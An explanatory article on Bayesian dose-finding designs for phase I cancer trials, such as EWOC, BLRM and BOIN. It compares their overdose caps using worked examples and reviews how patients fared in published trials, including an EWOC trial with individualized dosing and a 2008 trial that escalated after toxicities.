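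This loss is one possible choice for *h*, the function in Bartroff and Lai's formula that concerns the current patient. Like the CRM, EWOC does not factor in the information the current dose could provide for treating later patients. The two methods use different criteria for what is best for the current patient.

The loss measures mistakes in milligrams, but an extra ten milligrams can raise the risk of toxicity far more on a steep dose-toxicity curve than on a shallow one. The quantile also does not depend on how far below the chosen dose the MTD might be. Suppose new evidence shifted the lowest quarter of the distribution from MTDs just under the chosen dose to MTDs half as large. EWOC would still give the same dose, even though the possible overdose would be much worse.

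Two mathematical results support the rule. Zacks, Rogatko and Babb proved, for a simpler model with one unknown, that EWOC's dose sequence has the smallest expected total underdosing of all sequences that keep to the bound. In this sense, the method approaches the MTD as fast as possible. Tighiouart and Rogatko proved that EWOC also meets Cheung's principle of coherence. Their proof covers a constant α, and Wheeler and his co-authors warn that raising α regardless of results can break coherence.

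### A cap on an upper limit

In *Critical aspects of the Bayesian approach to phase I cancer trials* (2008), Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer introduced the design now known as the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM). It also has two unknowns, here written *c* and *b*, and measures each dose $d_j$ against a reference dose $d^*$:

$$\text{logit}\,p_j = \log c + b \log(d_j / d^*)$$

The last term is zero at the reference dose, so *c* is the odds of a DLT at that dose. The parameter *b* sets how steeply toxicity rises with the dose.

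The investigators choose a range of DLT rates that they consider acceptable. As Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A hybrid design for dose-finding oncology clinical trials*, describe the rule, the trial may not use a dose if

$$\Pr(p_j > \text{upper limit} \mid \text{data}) \ge 0.25$$

The next cohort gets whichever remaining dose is most likely to have a DLT rate in the acceptable range. This design first rules out dangerous doses and then chooses among the rest, whereas EWOC uses a single quantile to do both at once.

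The two caps also use different thresholds. EWOC caps the probability that a dose is above the MTD. Because toxicity rises with the dose, this is the same as the probability that the dose's DLT rate exceeds the target. The BLRM caps the probability that the DLT rate exceeds the top of the acceptable range, which is higher than the target. For the same posterior, a 25% cap is therefore looser in the BLRM than in EWOC.

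Published descriptions often don't clearly distinguish EWOC from the BLRM. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) describes a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib as using EWOC. The trial's rule was to give the largest dose with less than a 25% probability that the DLT risk exceeded 33%. To judge how cautious a trial was, a reader needs the percentage, the limit and the prior, because the design's name doesn't specify them. The BLRM is still used. In *U-DESPE*, Andrillon, Micallef and colleagues (2025) report on a trial that used it to choose doses of the cancer drug Debio 0123, from 30 to 350 mg, for 27 patients.

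### The cap in the three-curve example

After three patients at dose 1 had no DLT, the posterior probabilities in the three-curve example were 0.409 for the mild curve, 0.347 for the middle one and 0.244 for the harsh one. The probability that a dose is an overdose is the sum of the probabilities of the curves on which its DLT risk exceeds the upper limit of 0.33, and the design caps that sum at 25%.

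| Dose | Curves above 0.33 | Overdose probability | Under a 25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | allowed |
| 2 | harsh (0.40) | 0.244 | allowed |
| 3 | middle (0.35), harsh (0.60) | 0.591 | forbidden |
| 4 | middle (0.50), harsh (0.80) | 0.591 | forbidden |

The next cohort gets dose 2, whereas the basic CRM would give it dose 3. A ban on skipping doses has the same effect here, but it would allow dose 3 if three more patients had no DLT. The cap would still rule out dose 3 in that case, because dose 3 would have an overdose probability of 0.44.

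The cap also makes the trial more cautious than the CRM after a DLT. If one of the first three patients had had a DLT, the probability of the harsh curve would have risen to 0.504. The CRM would still have moved up to dose 2, where the average toxicity would have been 0.28, close to the target of 0.30, but the cap would have kept the trial at dose 1.

Dose 2 passes only narrowly. After two patients without a DLT instead of three, its overdose probability would be 0.272 and the cap would forbid it. The cap would also forbid it if the investigators had started with a probability of 35% for the harsh curve instead of 33%. The upper limit matters just as much. If it were 0.36 instead of 0.33, the middle curve would no longer count as an overdose at dose 3, so that dose's overdose probability would drop from 0.591 to 0.244 and the cap would allow it. Small changes have larger effects with only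 three curves than in a real model, which spreads the probability over many. But a real trial also has a sharp threshold, and investigators can't know their prior to within two percentage points.

### Interval designs and the 95% rule

Interval designs apply a posterior probability much more loosely. They drop the shared curve and judge the current dose mainly by its own results. They are popular because statisticians can work out every decision in advance and give the doctors a table.

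The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) compares the observed rate of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) at the current dose with two fixed boundaries. *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design* (Yuan, Hess and colleagues, 2016) gives boundaries of 23.6% and 35.8% for a target rate of 30%. The next cohort gets a higher dose if the observed rate is at or below the lower boundary, a lower dose if it is at or above the upper boundary, and the same dose if it is in between. With three patients treated at a dose, the dose goes up after no DLTs, stays the same after one, and goes down after two or three, much as in the 3+3 design. The boundaries minimize the chance of a wrong decision, assuming by default that the true DLT rate is 0.6, 1 or 1.4 times the target.

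BOIN adds a rule for eliminating doses. According to Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, once at least three patients have received a dose, the trial drops that dose and every higher one if

$$\Pr(p_j > \theta \mid \text{data at dose } j) > 0.95$$

The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every DLT rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the lowest dose fails the test, the trial ends without an MTD.

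The modified toxicity probability interval design (mTPI), which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2010) introduced in *A modified toxicity probability interval method for dose-finding trials*, uses the same 95% threshold. For ordinary dose decisions, it splits the possible DLT rates into three intervals: too low, acceptable and too high. It then divides each interval's posterior probability by the interval's width, and the interval with the largest result determines whether the dose goes up, stays the same or goes down.

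Dividing by the interval's width can produce strange decisions. With a target of 30%, an acceptable range of 25% to 35%, and a uniform prior, three DLTs in six patients give an 80% posterior probability that the true rate is above 35%, and only a 13% probability that it is acceptable. But the interval above 35% is 6.5 times as wide as the acceptable one, so the scores are 0.80/0.65 = 1.23 and 0.13/0.10 = 1.29, and the trial stays at this dose. The 95% rule doesn't apply, because the probability that the rate exceeds the 30% target is 87%. Liao and colleagues single out this case and propose moving down whenever the probability that the rate is above the acceptable range reaches about 75%.

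In *Keyboard*, Yan, Mandrekar and Yuan (2017) proposed the keyboard design, partly because mTPI tends to overdose patients. The keyboard design compares intervals of equal width. In the case above, the interval from 45% to 55% has a posterior probability of about 22%, compared with 13% for the acceptable range, so the design lowers the dose. In the keyboard software by Zhou and Yuan (2020), the rule for eliminating doses has the same form as BOIN's, and users set the threshold.

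### How far apart are 25% and 95%?

Suppose the limit is a DLT rate of 25%, three patients have received a dose, and the prior is uniform. The table compares the two thresholds, showing the posterior probability that the dose is too toxic and the resulting decision under each rule. BOIN's boundaries for a 25% target are 19.7% and 29.8%.

| DLTs in three patients | Probability that the rate exceeds 25% | 25% cap | BOIN's next move | 95% rule |
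|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | forbidden | up | keep the dose |
| 1 | 0.74 | forbidden | down | keep the dose |
| 2 | 0.949 | forbidden | down | keep the dose |
| 3 | 0.996 | forbidden | down | eliminate it |

A 25% cap would forbid the dose even after three patients without a DLT. The 95% rule would narrowly keep it available after two DLTs in three patients. BOIN would still move to a lower dose after those two DLTs, but the trial may return to the higher dose if patients on the lower one do well. Among six patients, it would take four DLTs to eliminate the dose.

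No trial would combine a 25% cap with this uniform prior, because the first patient could never start. The prior gives a dose a 75% probability of exceeding the limit before anyone has received it. A strict cap needs a model or a prior that rates the low doses as fairly safe from the start and lowers the estimated risk of higher doses when lower ones give good results. The protection the cap gives at the next dose therefore depends on how sound those assumptions are.

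The uniform prior has the opposite effect on the 95% rule. An untried dose starts with a 75% probability of being too toxic, which is below the threshold, so with independent priors the rule can never stop the first cohort from receiving it. EWOC and the BLRM check a dose before anyone has had it, whereas the elimination rule applies only after at least three people have. It can therefore only limit how many more patients receive a very toxic dose. The high threshold makes sense because eliminating a dose is irreversible. Ji and colleagues point out that a trial can end by chance even when the starting dose is safe, and a lower threshold would make that mistake more common.

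Liao and colleagues compare the designs on data from a real trial of an antibody, in which the MTD was the highest dose not expected to cause DLTs in 33% or more of patients. One of five patients at the fifth dose had a DLT, as did two of six at the sixth. The BLRM recommended a new dose between the two. Under BOIN and mTPI, patients would have continued to receive the sixth dose, while the 3+3 design would have selected the fifth as the MTD. Liao and colleagues call the sixth dose too toxic, but two DLTs in six patients can't establish that. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 33% is 58%. A design that caps this probability at 25% would therefore exclude the sixth dose, but one that excludes a dose only when the probability exceeds 95% would still allow it.

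### What the cap guarantees

If every dose has at most a 25% probability of being an overdose when the doctors choose it, the expected number of overdosed patients is at most a quarter of the total, or 7.5 in a trial with 30 patients. *GUIP1*, a paper on software for these designs, describes EWOC's guarantee as a limit on the expected proportion of patients who receive a dose above the MTD.

This expectation is an average over all the drugs that the prior treats as possible, so it gives no such limit for any particular drug. In the three-curve example, dose 2 has an overdose probability of 0.244. Patients in the same trial share the same unknown curve, so if the drug is harsh, all three patients in the next cohort get an overdose at that dose, and otherwise none of them does. About a quarter of the trials that reach this point therefore overdose the whole cohort, and in those trials there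 is a 78% chance that at least one of the three patients has a DLT.

The guarantee also covers only doses, not injuries. Suppose the target is one third and the investigators give all 30 patients exactly the MTD. Nobody receives an overdose, yet the expected number of DLTs is ten, and about one such trial in six would have 13 or more. Investigators accept these injuries when they choose the target toxicity rate, before the cap applies. J. G. Wright made a related point on the PharmPK mailing list, calling EWOC's name a little misleading because the changed loss function, though sensible, "can never actually CONTROL whether or not you overdose".

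The posterior is also only as accurate as the prior and the model. Suppose the investigators in the three-curve example had given the harsh curve a probability of 10%. The cap would then have let the trial start at dose 2, with a calculated overdose probability of 10%. If one in three drugs of this kind is harsh, a third of the first cohorts in such trials would receive an overdose despite the 25% cap, and the calculation would not reveal the problem beforehand.

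The standard model also assumes that all patients have the same MTD. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe simulations in which two groups of patients had different MTDs, and more patients received overdoses when the design ignored this difference. Including an unnecessary patient characteristic in the model did little harm, so they recommend including a characteristic when it is unclear whether it matters.

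Simulating particular curves is therefore a useful check, because statisticians can choose ones that the prior did not favour. Babb and his co-authors found in their simulations that EWOC overdosed a smaller share of patients than a variant of the CRM did, caused fewer DLTs and estimated the MTD about as accurately. Later simulations by Chu, Lin and Shih, which Tighiouart and Rogatko summarize, also found fewer overdoses than with the CRM, though EWOC with a fixed α was slower to settle on the MTD. These results support the claim that the cap makes a trial more cautious than one that uses the CRM, but they don't show that the share of overdoses stays below α for every drug, and there is no mathematical reason to expect it to.

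## What happened to patients in trials that used these designs?

In a review of 53 trials that used a statistical model to choose doses, an average of about one patient in five received more than the dose that the trial finally recommended, and nearly one in five had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). Fifty-three trials is a small number for designs that date from the 1990s, and most investigators have never used these designs.

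### How many trials have used a model

*Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* (Love, Brown and colleagues, 2017) cites a count of 1,235 phase I cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006. Only 1.6% used a model-based design, and three trials used escalation with overdose control (EWOC). For 2012 to 2014, the share using model-based designs was 6.4%. Li and colleagues cite 7% for 2014 to 2019, plus 1% for interval designs such as BOIN, and found about 10% using model-based designs in their own sample from 2020 to 2022. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the surveys searched for trials in different ways and Li and colleagues left out 72 papers they could not access, but the rise has clearly been slow.

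EWOC accounts for a small part of this. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues knew of twenty published trials that had used it when they wrote *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (2015). André Rogatko is one of the method's inventors, so he is unlikely to have missed many.

Love and colleagues asked 200 people who worked on dose-finding trials, or had signed up for a workshop on them, what kept them from using a model. Of the 79 who replied, 57% cited a lack of training, 53% said that lead investigators preferred the 3+3 design, and 50% said that they had too few resources to design a trial before it was funded. About one in six had had a bad experience with an alternative design. In the written comments, the most common complaint was that a model-based trial had turned out slower or larger than a typical 3+3 trial. Love and colleagues answer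 that the reason to use a model is to get a better dose recommendation, not a smaller trial. That is a fair reply, but the phase I team would have to do extra work for a benefit that mostly appears in later trials.

### The review of 53 trials

*Adaptive dose-finding studies* (Iasonos and O'Quigley, 2014) covers trials published between January 2003 and September 2013 in which a model had guided the doses. Slides by Iasonos and Wages (2020), titled *Impact of model complexity on adaptive dose-finding methods*, describe the selection in more detail. Database searches produced 64 records and other sources another 39. After removing a duplicate, the reviewers read 102 papers and excluded 49, mainly because they were about statistical methods (27) or reported trials that had not used a model (15).

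Of the remaining 53 trials, 23 used the ordinary continual reassessment method (CRM), nine used a version with a continuous range of doses, and 12 used EWOC. Eight used the time-to-event CRM, which lets new patients join before earlier ones have finished their observation period and counts incomplete follow-up as partial evidence of safety. The last trial used a version that also accounted for milder side effects.

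The average trial enrolled 35 patients, of whom 25 provided usable data on dose-limiting toxicities. It tested five dose levels, lasted about two years and had a target toxicity rate of 26%, although targets ranged from 10% to 33%. Slightly under half of the trials tested a combination of treatments.

| Outcome | Average |
|---|---|
| Patients who received less than the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) | 41% |
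| Patients who received the MTD | 39% |
| Patients who received more than the MTD | 19% |
| Patients at the MTD or one level from it | 74% |
| Patients with a DLT, all doses | 18% |
| Patients with a DLT, doses above the MTD | 36% |

Iasonos and O'Quigley conclude that the designs are safe and note that the overall DLT rate was lower than in previous reports. But the rate was also well below the average target of 26%, probably mainly because twice as many patients received too little of the drug as received too much. A low DLT rate benefits patients only if the doses were high enough to have a chance of helping them.

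The averages also give a rough idea of the doses at which DLTs occurred. With 25 patients and a DLT rate of 18%, a typical trial had about 4.5 DLTs. An average of 4.7 patients received a dose above the MTD, and 36% of them, or about 1.7, had a DLT. The other 2.8 DLTs, well over half, therefore occurred at doses the trial ultimately considered acceptable. **A cap that kept every patient at or below the MTD would not have prevented most of the DLTs.** These estimates are approximate because the calculation multiplies averages from trials of different sizes.

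In this review, "the MTD" means the dose that investigators named as the MTD at the end of each trial, which may not have been the true one. This also biases the toxicity rates. Investigators decide that a dose is too high partly because several patients have had DLTs at it, and some of those DLTs are due to chance, so the true toxicity of the doses above the MTD was probably somewhat lower than 36%. Doses that had few DLTs by chance were more likely to be recommended, so their true toxicity was probably higher than the observed rate.

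For similar reasons, the 19% of patients treated above the MTD does not confirm that EWOC's 25% limit works. Only 12 of the 53 trials used EWOC, and the limit applies to the true MTD, not the dose a trial finally chose as its MTD. A trial could stay within the limit at every step and still have treated none or half of its patients above the chosen dose.

Averages can also hide a few bad trials. Iasonos and Wages list three of the 53 as problematic. In a trial of imatinib and docetaxel for prostate cancer, eight of the ten patients who received more than the MTD had DLTs. In a trial that combined cisplatin, gemcitabine and radiation for pancreatic cancer, four of eight such patients did. In the third, the model recommended a higher dose after both patients at the current dose had DLTs. Iasonos and Wages attribute these problems to cohort size, the choice of prior and the length of the observation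 period.

### How the 3+3 design compares

A DLT rate of 18% means little without a rate from another design to compare it with. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) compared 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs given alone, all published between 2000 and April 2010 and all of which had reached an MTD. Their designs included the 3+3, a modified CRM and, in many trials, accelerated titration. Accelerated titration starts by giving each dose to a single patient, often raising the dose in large steps, and switches to the 3+3 rule once side effects appear.

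| | 3+3 | Accelerated titration | Modified CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| Dose levels tested (median) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| MTD as a multiple of the starting dose (mean) | 9 | 22 | 30 |
| Patients above the MTD (mean) | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Patients above the MTD (range) | 0–40 | 1–28 | 0–7 |

The trials with a modified CRM escalated more than three times as far from their starting dose as the 3+3 trials, yet treated fewer than half as many patients above the MTD. The mean number of patients treated below the MTD was similar for all three designs, between 19 and 23.

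The CRM's apparent advantage comes from only six such trials, so Le Tourneau and colleagues call their conclusions hypothesis-generating. The investigators also chose their own designs, and they probably picked a faster one when animal studies had shown a wide gap between effective and harmful doses. A drug like that is easier to escalate safely under any rule. Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau (2015) repeat the warning in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, although their article is subtitled a "requiem for the 3 + 3 design".

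The average of nine patients above the MTD is also odd, because the basic 3+3 rule stops at the first dose where two patients have DLTs and gives that dose to at most six people. Following the rule can't produce that average, or the 40 patients in one trial. Le Tourneau and colleagues say the published reports did not explain the extra patients. In a few trials, the investigators later lowered the MTD because of toxicities that appeared after the observation period. The comparison therefore reflects how doctors ran these trials at least as much as the designs they named.

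In their newer sample, Li and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in DLT rates between designs, but they advise against simply comparing the rates. A trial that aims for a higher DLT rate should have more DLTs, and the CRM usually aims for 20% to 30%, whereas a 3+3 trial usually accepts a dose when no more than one patient in six has had a DLT.

Statisticians have tried to avoid these difficulties by rerunning published 3+3 trials with model-based designs. In about 40% of cases, the rerun selected a higher dose than the original trial. This fits the 3+3 design's low implied target toxicity rate of about 20%. But when the model recommends a dose that the real patients did not get, the statisticians have to assume the results. Paoletti and colleagues point out that nobody can strictly apply a design that needs 44 patients to data from a trial that had only 38. A rerun also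 doesn't show whether the higher dose was better.

### One EWOC trial from start to finish

*Individualized patient dosing in phase I clinical trials* (Cheng, Babb and colleagues, 2004) describes a lung cancer trial in which investigators calculated a separate dose for each patient. The trial therefore shows how an overdose cap works for an individual patient in much more detail than averages over many trials can.

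The drug, PNU-214936, combined a modified toxin from staphylococcus bacteria with a fragment of a mouse antibody that binds to tumour cells. The toxin provokes a strong immune reaction, which the investigators hoped to direct at the tumour. Many people already have antibodies against the toxin, and these neutralize some of the drug. A dose that is harmless to someone with many of these antibodies could therefore be dangerous to someone with few, so a single MTD for everybody would have made little sense.

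The doctors measured each patient's antibody level before treatment. The model, which Tighiouart and Rogatko set out in general form, adds this measurement, *w*, to EWOC's usual logistic curve:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{DLT} \mid x, w) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \eta w$$

Here *x* is the dose, and η describes how the antibody level changes the risk. Setting the probability of a DLT equal to the target θ and solving for the dose gives an MTD for each antibody level:

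$$\gamma(w) = \frac{\text{logit}\,\theta - \beta_0 - \eta w}{\beta_1}$$

If antibodies protect against the drug, η is negative and the MTD rises with *w*. EWOC applies the feasibility bound to the MTD for each patient's own antibody level, and otherwise works as usual. Each patient's result updates the estimates of the same three unknowns, so a DLT in a patient with few antibodies also affects the dose for the next patient with many antibodies. Tighiouart and Rogatko list this trial among those that used a varying feasibility bound, like the Philadelphia trial of R115777.

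Seventy-eight people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer received the drug as a three-hour infusion on four consecutive days. Fever affected 82% of them and low blood pressure 57%, but only 2.6% had severe (grade 3 or 4) fever and 9% had severe low blood pressure. Eight patients (about 10%) had a DLT. That rate is hard to compare with the 18% in the review because this trial counted only grade 4 side effects in the first five days, while most protocols also count grade 3.

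At the end of the trial, the estimated MTD was 103 nanograms per kilogram for patients with the lowest antibody levels and 601 for those with levels of 91 to 150 picomoles per millilitre. Giving everybody the higher dose would have exposed the first group to nearly six times their MTD, while the lower dose would have given the second group about a sixth of theirs. Five of the 66 patients whose tumours the doctors could assess had a minor response.

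Cheng and colleagues conclude that EWOC adjusted the doses to the patients while protecting them from overdoses. The evidence for the adjustment is stronger than the evidence for the protection. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how many DLTs another design would have caused, and the number of patients dosed above their true MTD is unknown.

The trial of a successor drug, ABR-217620, shows how much depended on measuring the right thing. The developers had altered the toxin so that existing antibodies would interfere less. Tighiouart and Rogatko report that the trial again used EWOC with antibody levels in the model, and that its target toxicity rate was 20%. Six of the 39 patients (15%) had DLTs, so the trial as a whole looked safe.

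However, the investigators had changed the protocol partway through to admit people with kidney and pancreatic cancer as well as lung cancer, and the model did not include the type of cancer. Four of the 11 kidney cancer patients (36%) had a dose-limiting toxicity, compared with two of the other 28 patients (7%). Tighiouart and Rogatko conclude that the trial overdosed the kidney cancer patients and underdosed the others. Their 95% interval for the effect of cancer type narrowly includes zero, and with so few patients, chance could explain some of the difference.

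The missing variable may not have been the only cause. The feasibility bound was 25% for the first nine patients, who made up less than a quarter of the trial, and then rose by five percentage points with each new patient, up to 50%. From about the fourteenth patient onwards, the design therefore targeted the median of the posterior distribution and no longer gave overdoses any extra weight.

### How many patients die from the treatment

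A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) can be a few days of dangerously low blood counts or a death, and the DLT rate counts both equally. Deaths are the clearest measure of serious harm, but they are so rare that individual trials provide little information about them.

The usual baseline is Horstmann and colleagues' review of phase I trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute between 1991 and 2002. According to Rogatko and colleagues' summary, the review covered 460 trials and 11,935 participants, and 10.6% of the participants assessed for a response had one. Horstmann and colleagues put the rate of death from toxic effects at about 0.5% of participants. Most of these trials did not use a model to choose doses, so this rate describes phase I trials in general.

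At that rate, only about one in seven trials with 30 patients would have any deaths from toxicity. The 53 trials that Iasonos and O'Quigley reviewed had an average of 25 to 35 patients each, so we would expect roughly six to nine such deaths in total. If model-based designs raised the risk by half, we would expect ten to fourteen, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Reviews of this kind therefore can't show whether a design prevents or causes deaths unless the effect is very large.

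Doctors also have to decide which deaths the drug caused. Of the Singapore phase I patients, 17% died within 90 days, mostly people who were already seriously ill. If doctors attributed even a few deaths caused by the treatment to the cancer, the true toxic death rate would be much higher than the published one.

### Nobody knows the true MTD

Statisticians can count overdoses exactly in a simulation because they choose the true toxicity of each dose, but in a real trial they can only compare patients' doses with an estimate of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), which is often poor. After 33 patients in the first EWOC trial of R115777 in Philadelphia, the design would have given the next patient 328 mg per square metre, but the 95% interval for the MTD still ran from about 160 to 536 mg per square metre, about 70% of the range of doses that the investigators had allowed at the outset. If the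 true MTD was 200 mg per square metre, many of the patients whom a reviewer would count as correctly dosed had received an overdose.

Later experience with a drug provides a partial check on the dose chosen in phase I. According to Paoletti and colleagues, the FDA has approved about a quarter of cancer drugs at a dose different from the one identified in phase I trials. Most of those trials used the 3+3 design, but model-based designs can have the same problem. The trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib used a 25% overdose cap, yet 62% of the patients at the MTD needed a lower dose after the third cycle of treatment.

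Reviews may also miss problem trials, because reviewers can only count trials whose results they can find, and teams may be less likely to publish a trial that they stopped early or whose design behaved strangely. The third problem trial on Iasonos and Wages's list is known in detail because statisticians wrote about it to explain what had gone wrong. It is hard to say how many similar cases were never published.

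There is also no study that randomly assigned designs to a large set of new drugs and tracked what happened to the patients and the recommended doses. Such a study would be expensive and slow because each drug would count as a single observation.

Many of the reviewers have a stake in the designs. John O'Quigley, who co-wrote the review of 53 trials, also co-invented the CRM, and Rogatko and Tighiouart have spent years developing EWOC. They know the trials well, and both groups have published unflattering cases. But it is a matter of judgement whether an 18% DLT rate shows that a design is safe or that it gives too many people too low a dose, and more judgements from people who did not develop the methods would be useful.

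The completed trials are good evidence that doctors can run model-based designs without frequent disasters. They are much weaker evidence that these designs harm fewer people than the 3+3 design does, and they barely test whether the overdose cap itself makes a difference.

### What regulators accept

Regulators have sometimes been more cautious than these designs require. Rogatko and colleagues, who were involved, report that in June 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected a plan to use EWOC in a trial of the drug OVI-117. The trial would have enrolled 30 patients, targeted a toxicity rate of 33%, and allowed any dose between 130 and 3,500 mg per square metre.

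The FDA asked the investigators to state the dose at each level in advance. They could treat one patient per level until someone had a moderate (grade 2) side effect that might be due to the drug, and then had to treat at least three per level. They could never more than double the dose, and after the first such side effect they could raise it by no more than 50%. If a third or more of the patients at a dose had dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), they could not go higher "even if the model recommends it". The investigators used accelerated titration instead.

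The FDA's limit on dose increases seems reasonable. With a 25% feasibility bound and the flat priors from Rogatko and colleagues' later simulations, if the first patient had no DLT at 130 mg, the second would have received about 970 mg, more than seven times as much. That dose would have been based almost entirely on the prior, since only one patient had been treated. The FDA's rule would have allowed 260 mg. Rogatko and colleagues object that the FDA had approved similar EWOC protocols before, and in their simulations EWOC did better than accelerated titration.

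This case does not mean that regulators rejected model-based designs in general. Love and colleagues note that British regulators endorse designs other than the 3+3, that European guidance on first-in-human trials does not prescribe a design, and that drug companies have found health authorities and ethics boards ready to accept model-based designs. Even so, more than 20% of the people they surveyed believed that regulators prefer the 3+3.

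The FDA moved further towards general acceptance of Bayesian methods on January 12, 2026, when it published draft guidance on trials whose main conclusions rest on a Bayesian analysis. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) considers the change most important for the large trials that confirm whether a drug works, and describes phase I as the most successful application of Bayesian methods so far. Ji helped invent the mTPI design, so this is again the view of someone with an interest in the field.

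According to Ji, the FDA wants companies to fix their criteria for success in advance, justify their priors and check how the results change under different ones. It also wants them to test the design beforehand, usually by simulation, in a range of plausible situations, and to supply the code and software details reviewers need to repeat the calculations. If reviewers hold phase I trials to the same standard, a company that proposes a 25% overdose cap will have to show how many patients would be overdosed under the design if the drug is more toxic than the prior suggests.

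## Why have Bayesian designs sometimes recommended doses that were too high?

In a trial that Neuenschwander and colleagues reported in 2008, the first two patients to receive 25 mg of a drug both had dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). The continual reassessment method (CRM) then recommended 40 mg for the next cohort. This recommendation resulted from the type of curve the investigators had chosen, their prior guesses and a decision to skip doses, not from a computing error. The trial is the third on Iasonos and Wages's list of problem trials.

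### From 10 mg to 25 mg

The dose ladder had 15 levels, from 1 to 250 mg, and the target toxicity rate was 30%. The investigators used the one-parameter power model, and their prior put the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) at the tenth level, 50 mg. They started at 1 mg and at first banned skipping levels. Oron and Hoff, who retell the trial step by step, point out that the ban conflicted with the model's recommendations from the first cohort on.

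Sixteen patients received 1, 2.5, 5 or 10 mg, and none had a DLT. By then the model's estimate of the MTD had risen to 100 mg. The investigators agreed to a smaller increase, from 10 mg to 25 mg, which still skipped two levels. After both patients given 25 mg had DLTs, the model's recommendation fell from 100 mg to 40 mg, still two levels above the dose that had harmed them. The investigators put the trial on hold.

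To illustrate how the model can produce this result, suppose the investigators had guessed DLT risks of 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 2.5% at the four lowest doses, 5% at 25 mg, 10% at 30 mg and 17% at 40 mg. In the power model, an exponent of 0.40 would give 25 mg a risk of 30%, but also give the four lowest doses risks of 16% to 23%. With those risks, the chance that sixteen patients at the four lowest doses would all avoid a DLT is only about 3%.

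The curve that best fits all 18 patients has an exponent of about 0.61. It puts the risk at 16% for 25 mg, although both patients given that dose had DLTs. The risk is 25% for 30 mg and 34% for 40 mg, so 40 mg is closest to the target risk. A curve with one unknown can't stay flat up to 10 mg and then rise steeply, so the good results at low doses lower the estimate at 25 mg.

### A second parameter and a stricter rule

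Neuenschwander and colleagues replaced the power model with the two-parameter Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM). They also changed the decision rule to penalize toxicity more heavily, and they wanted clinicians to see the posterior probabilities behind each recommendation. The new design recommended 20 mg. Nine more patients received that dose, two of them had DLTs, and 20 mg became the MTD. Even with these data, the original model would have selected 30 mg.

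*A207 NBG*, a guide to dose-finding software, helps to separate the effects of the two changes. It fits a two-parameter model to the trial's results up to the two DLTs (it lists 15 earlier patients instead of 16). If the next dose is the one with average toxicity closest to 30%, the trial stays at 25 mg. The dose drops to 20 mg only when the guide adds an overdose penalty that Mozgunov and Jaki proposed in *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule* (2020). The guide simplifies the prior and uses a different penalty, so it does not exactly reproduce the original analysis. Its results still suggest that the second parameter stopped the increase and the stricter rule lowered the dose.

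### How a coherent method made an incoherent recommendation

Raising the dose immediately after a DLT violates coherence, a principle Cheung introduced in 2005. For cohorts, the principle forbids raising the dose when the share of patients with DLTs in the latest cohort is at or above the target, and lowering it when the share is at or below the target. A coherent design therefore cannot raise the dose after both patients in a cohort of two have DLTs.

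Yet Cheung proved that the unmodified CRM is coherent. Because the model has only one unknown, a DLT raises the estimated toxicity of every dose. If the patient received the dose with an estimate closest to the target, the next dose up already had an estimate above the target, or it would have been closer. The DLT pushes that estimate further above the target. The current dose's estimate also rises, but it either stays below the target and gets closer to it, or ends up above the target and still lower than the next dose's estimate. In both cases the current dose remains closer to the target than the higher one, so the CRM doesn't escalate after a DLT.

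The argument works only if the patient received the dose that the model recommended. For this reason, *On the coherence of model-based dose-finding designs for drug combination trials* states Cheung's result for trials that start at the prior estimate of the MTD. In the 2008 trial, the model had recommended 100 mg, but the patients got 25 mg, five levels lower. The two DLTs lowered the recommendation by three levels, which still left it two levels above the dose the patients had received. This is consistent with the proof, since the recommendation did fall after the DLTs.

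Statisticians can look for incoherent moves before a trial starts. In a trial that treats *N* patients one at a time, the first *N* − 1 results determine every dose, so there are at most $2^{N-1}$ possible histories. A computer can check all 524,288 histories for a 20-patient trial. Investigators can also forbid incoherent moves. In the 2008 trial, however, a ban on increases after a DLT would only have kept the next cohort at 25 mg. Coherence never requires a design to lower a toxic dose, and in simulations designs sometimes don't lower it.

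Interval designs can be incoherent too, because they use the overall DLT rate at a dose and not just the latest result. If the sixth patient at a dose is the first to have a DLT, the rate is 17%, and a design that escalates whenever the rate is below 20% will still raise the dose. In Oron and Hoff's simulations with seven dose levels, one such design made at least one incoherent move in 87% of trials, while a well-calibrated CRM made none.

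### When no curve in the model is right

A second parameter helps only if one of the curves it adds is close to the truth. In the three-curve example, suppose the true DLT probabilities at the four doses are 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.90. The probabilities at doses 1 and 2 match the mild curve exactly, but none of the three curves has the sudden rise at dose 3.

Three patients receive dose 1, nine receive dose 2, and none has a DLT. With this drug, that happens about a third of the time.

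| Curve | Probability of these results | Posterior | DLT risk at dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.95³ × 0.90⁹ = 0.332 | 0.763 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.90³ × 0.80⁹ = 0.098 | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| Harsh | 0.80³ × 0.60⁹ = 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.60 |

The overdose probability at dose 3 is the combined probability of the middle and harsh curves, 0.24, so a 25% cap allows a dose at which 70% of patients will have a DLT. The cap also allows dose 4, because the same two curves exceed the limit there and the overdose probability is unchanged. The basic CRM would choose dose 4, since that dose's average toxicity of 0.31 is closest to the target of 0.30. Only a rule against skipping doses prevents the next cohort from receiving dose 4, which harms 90% of patients.

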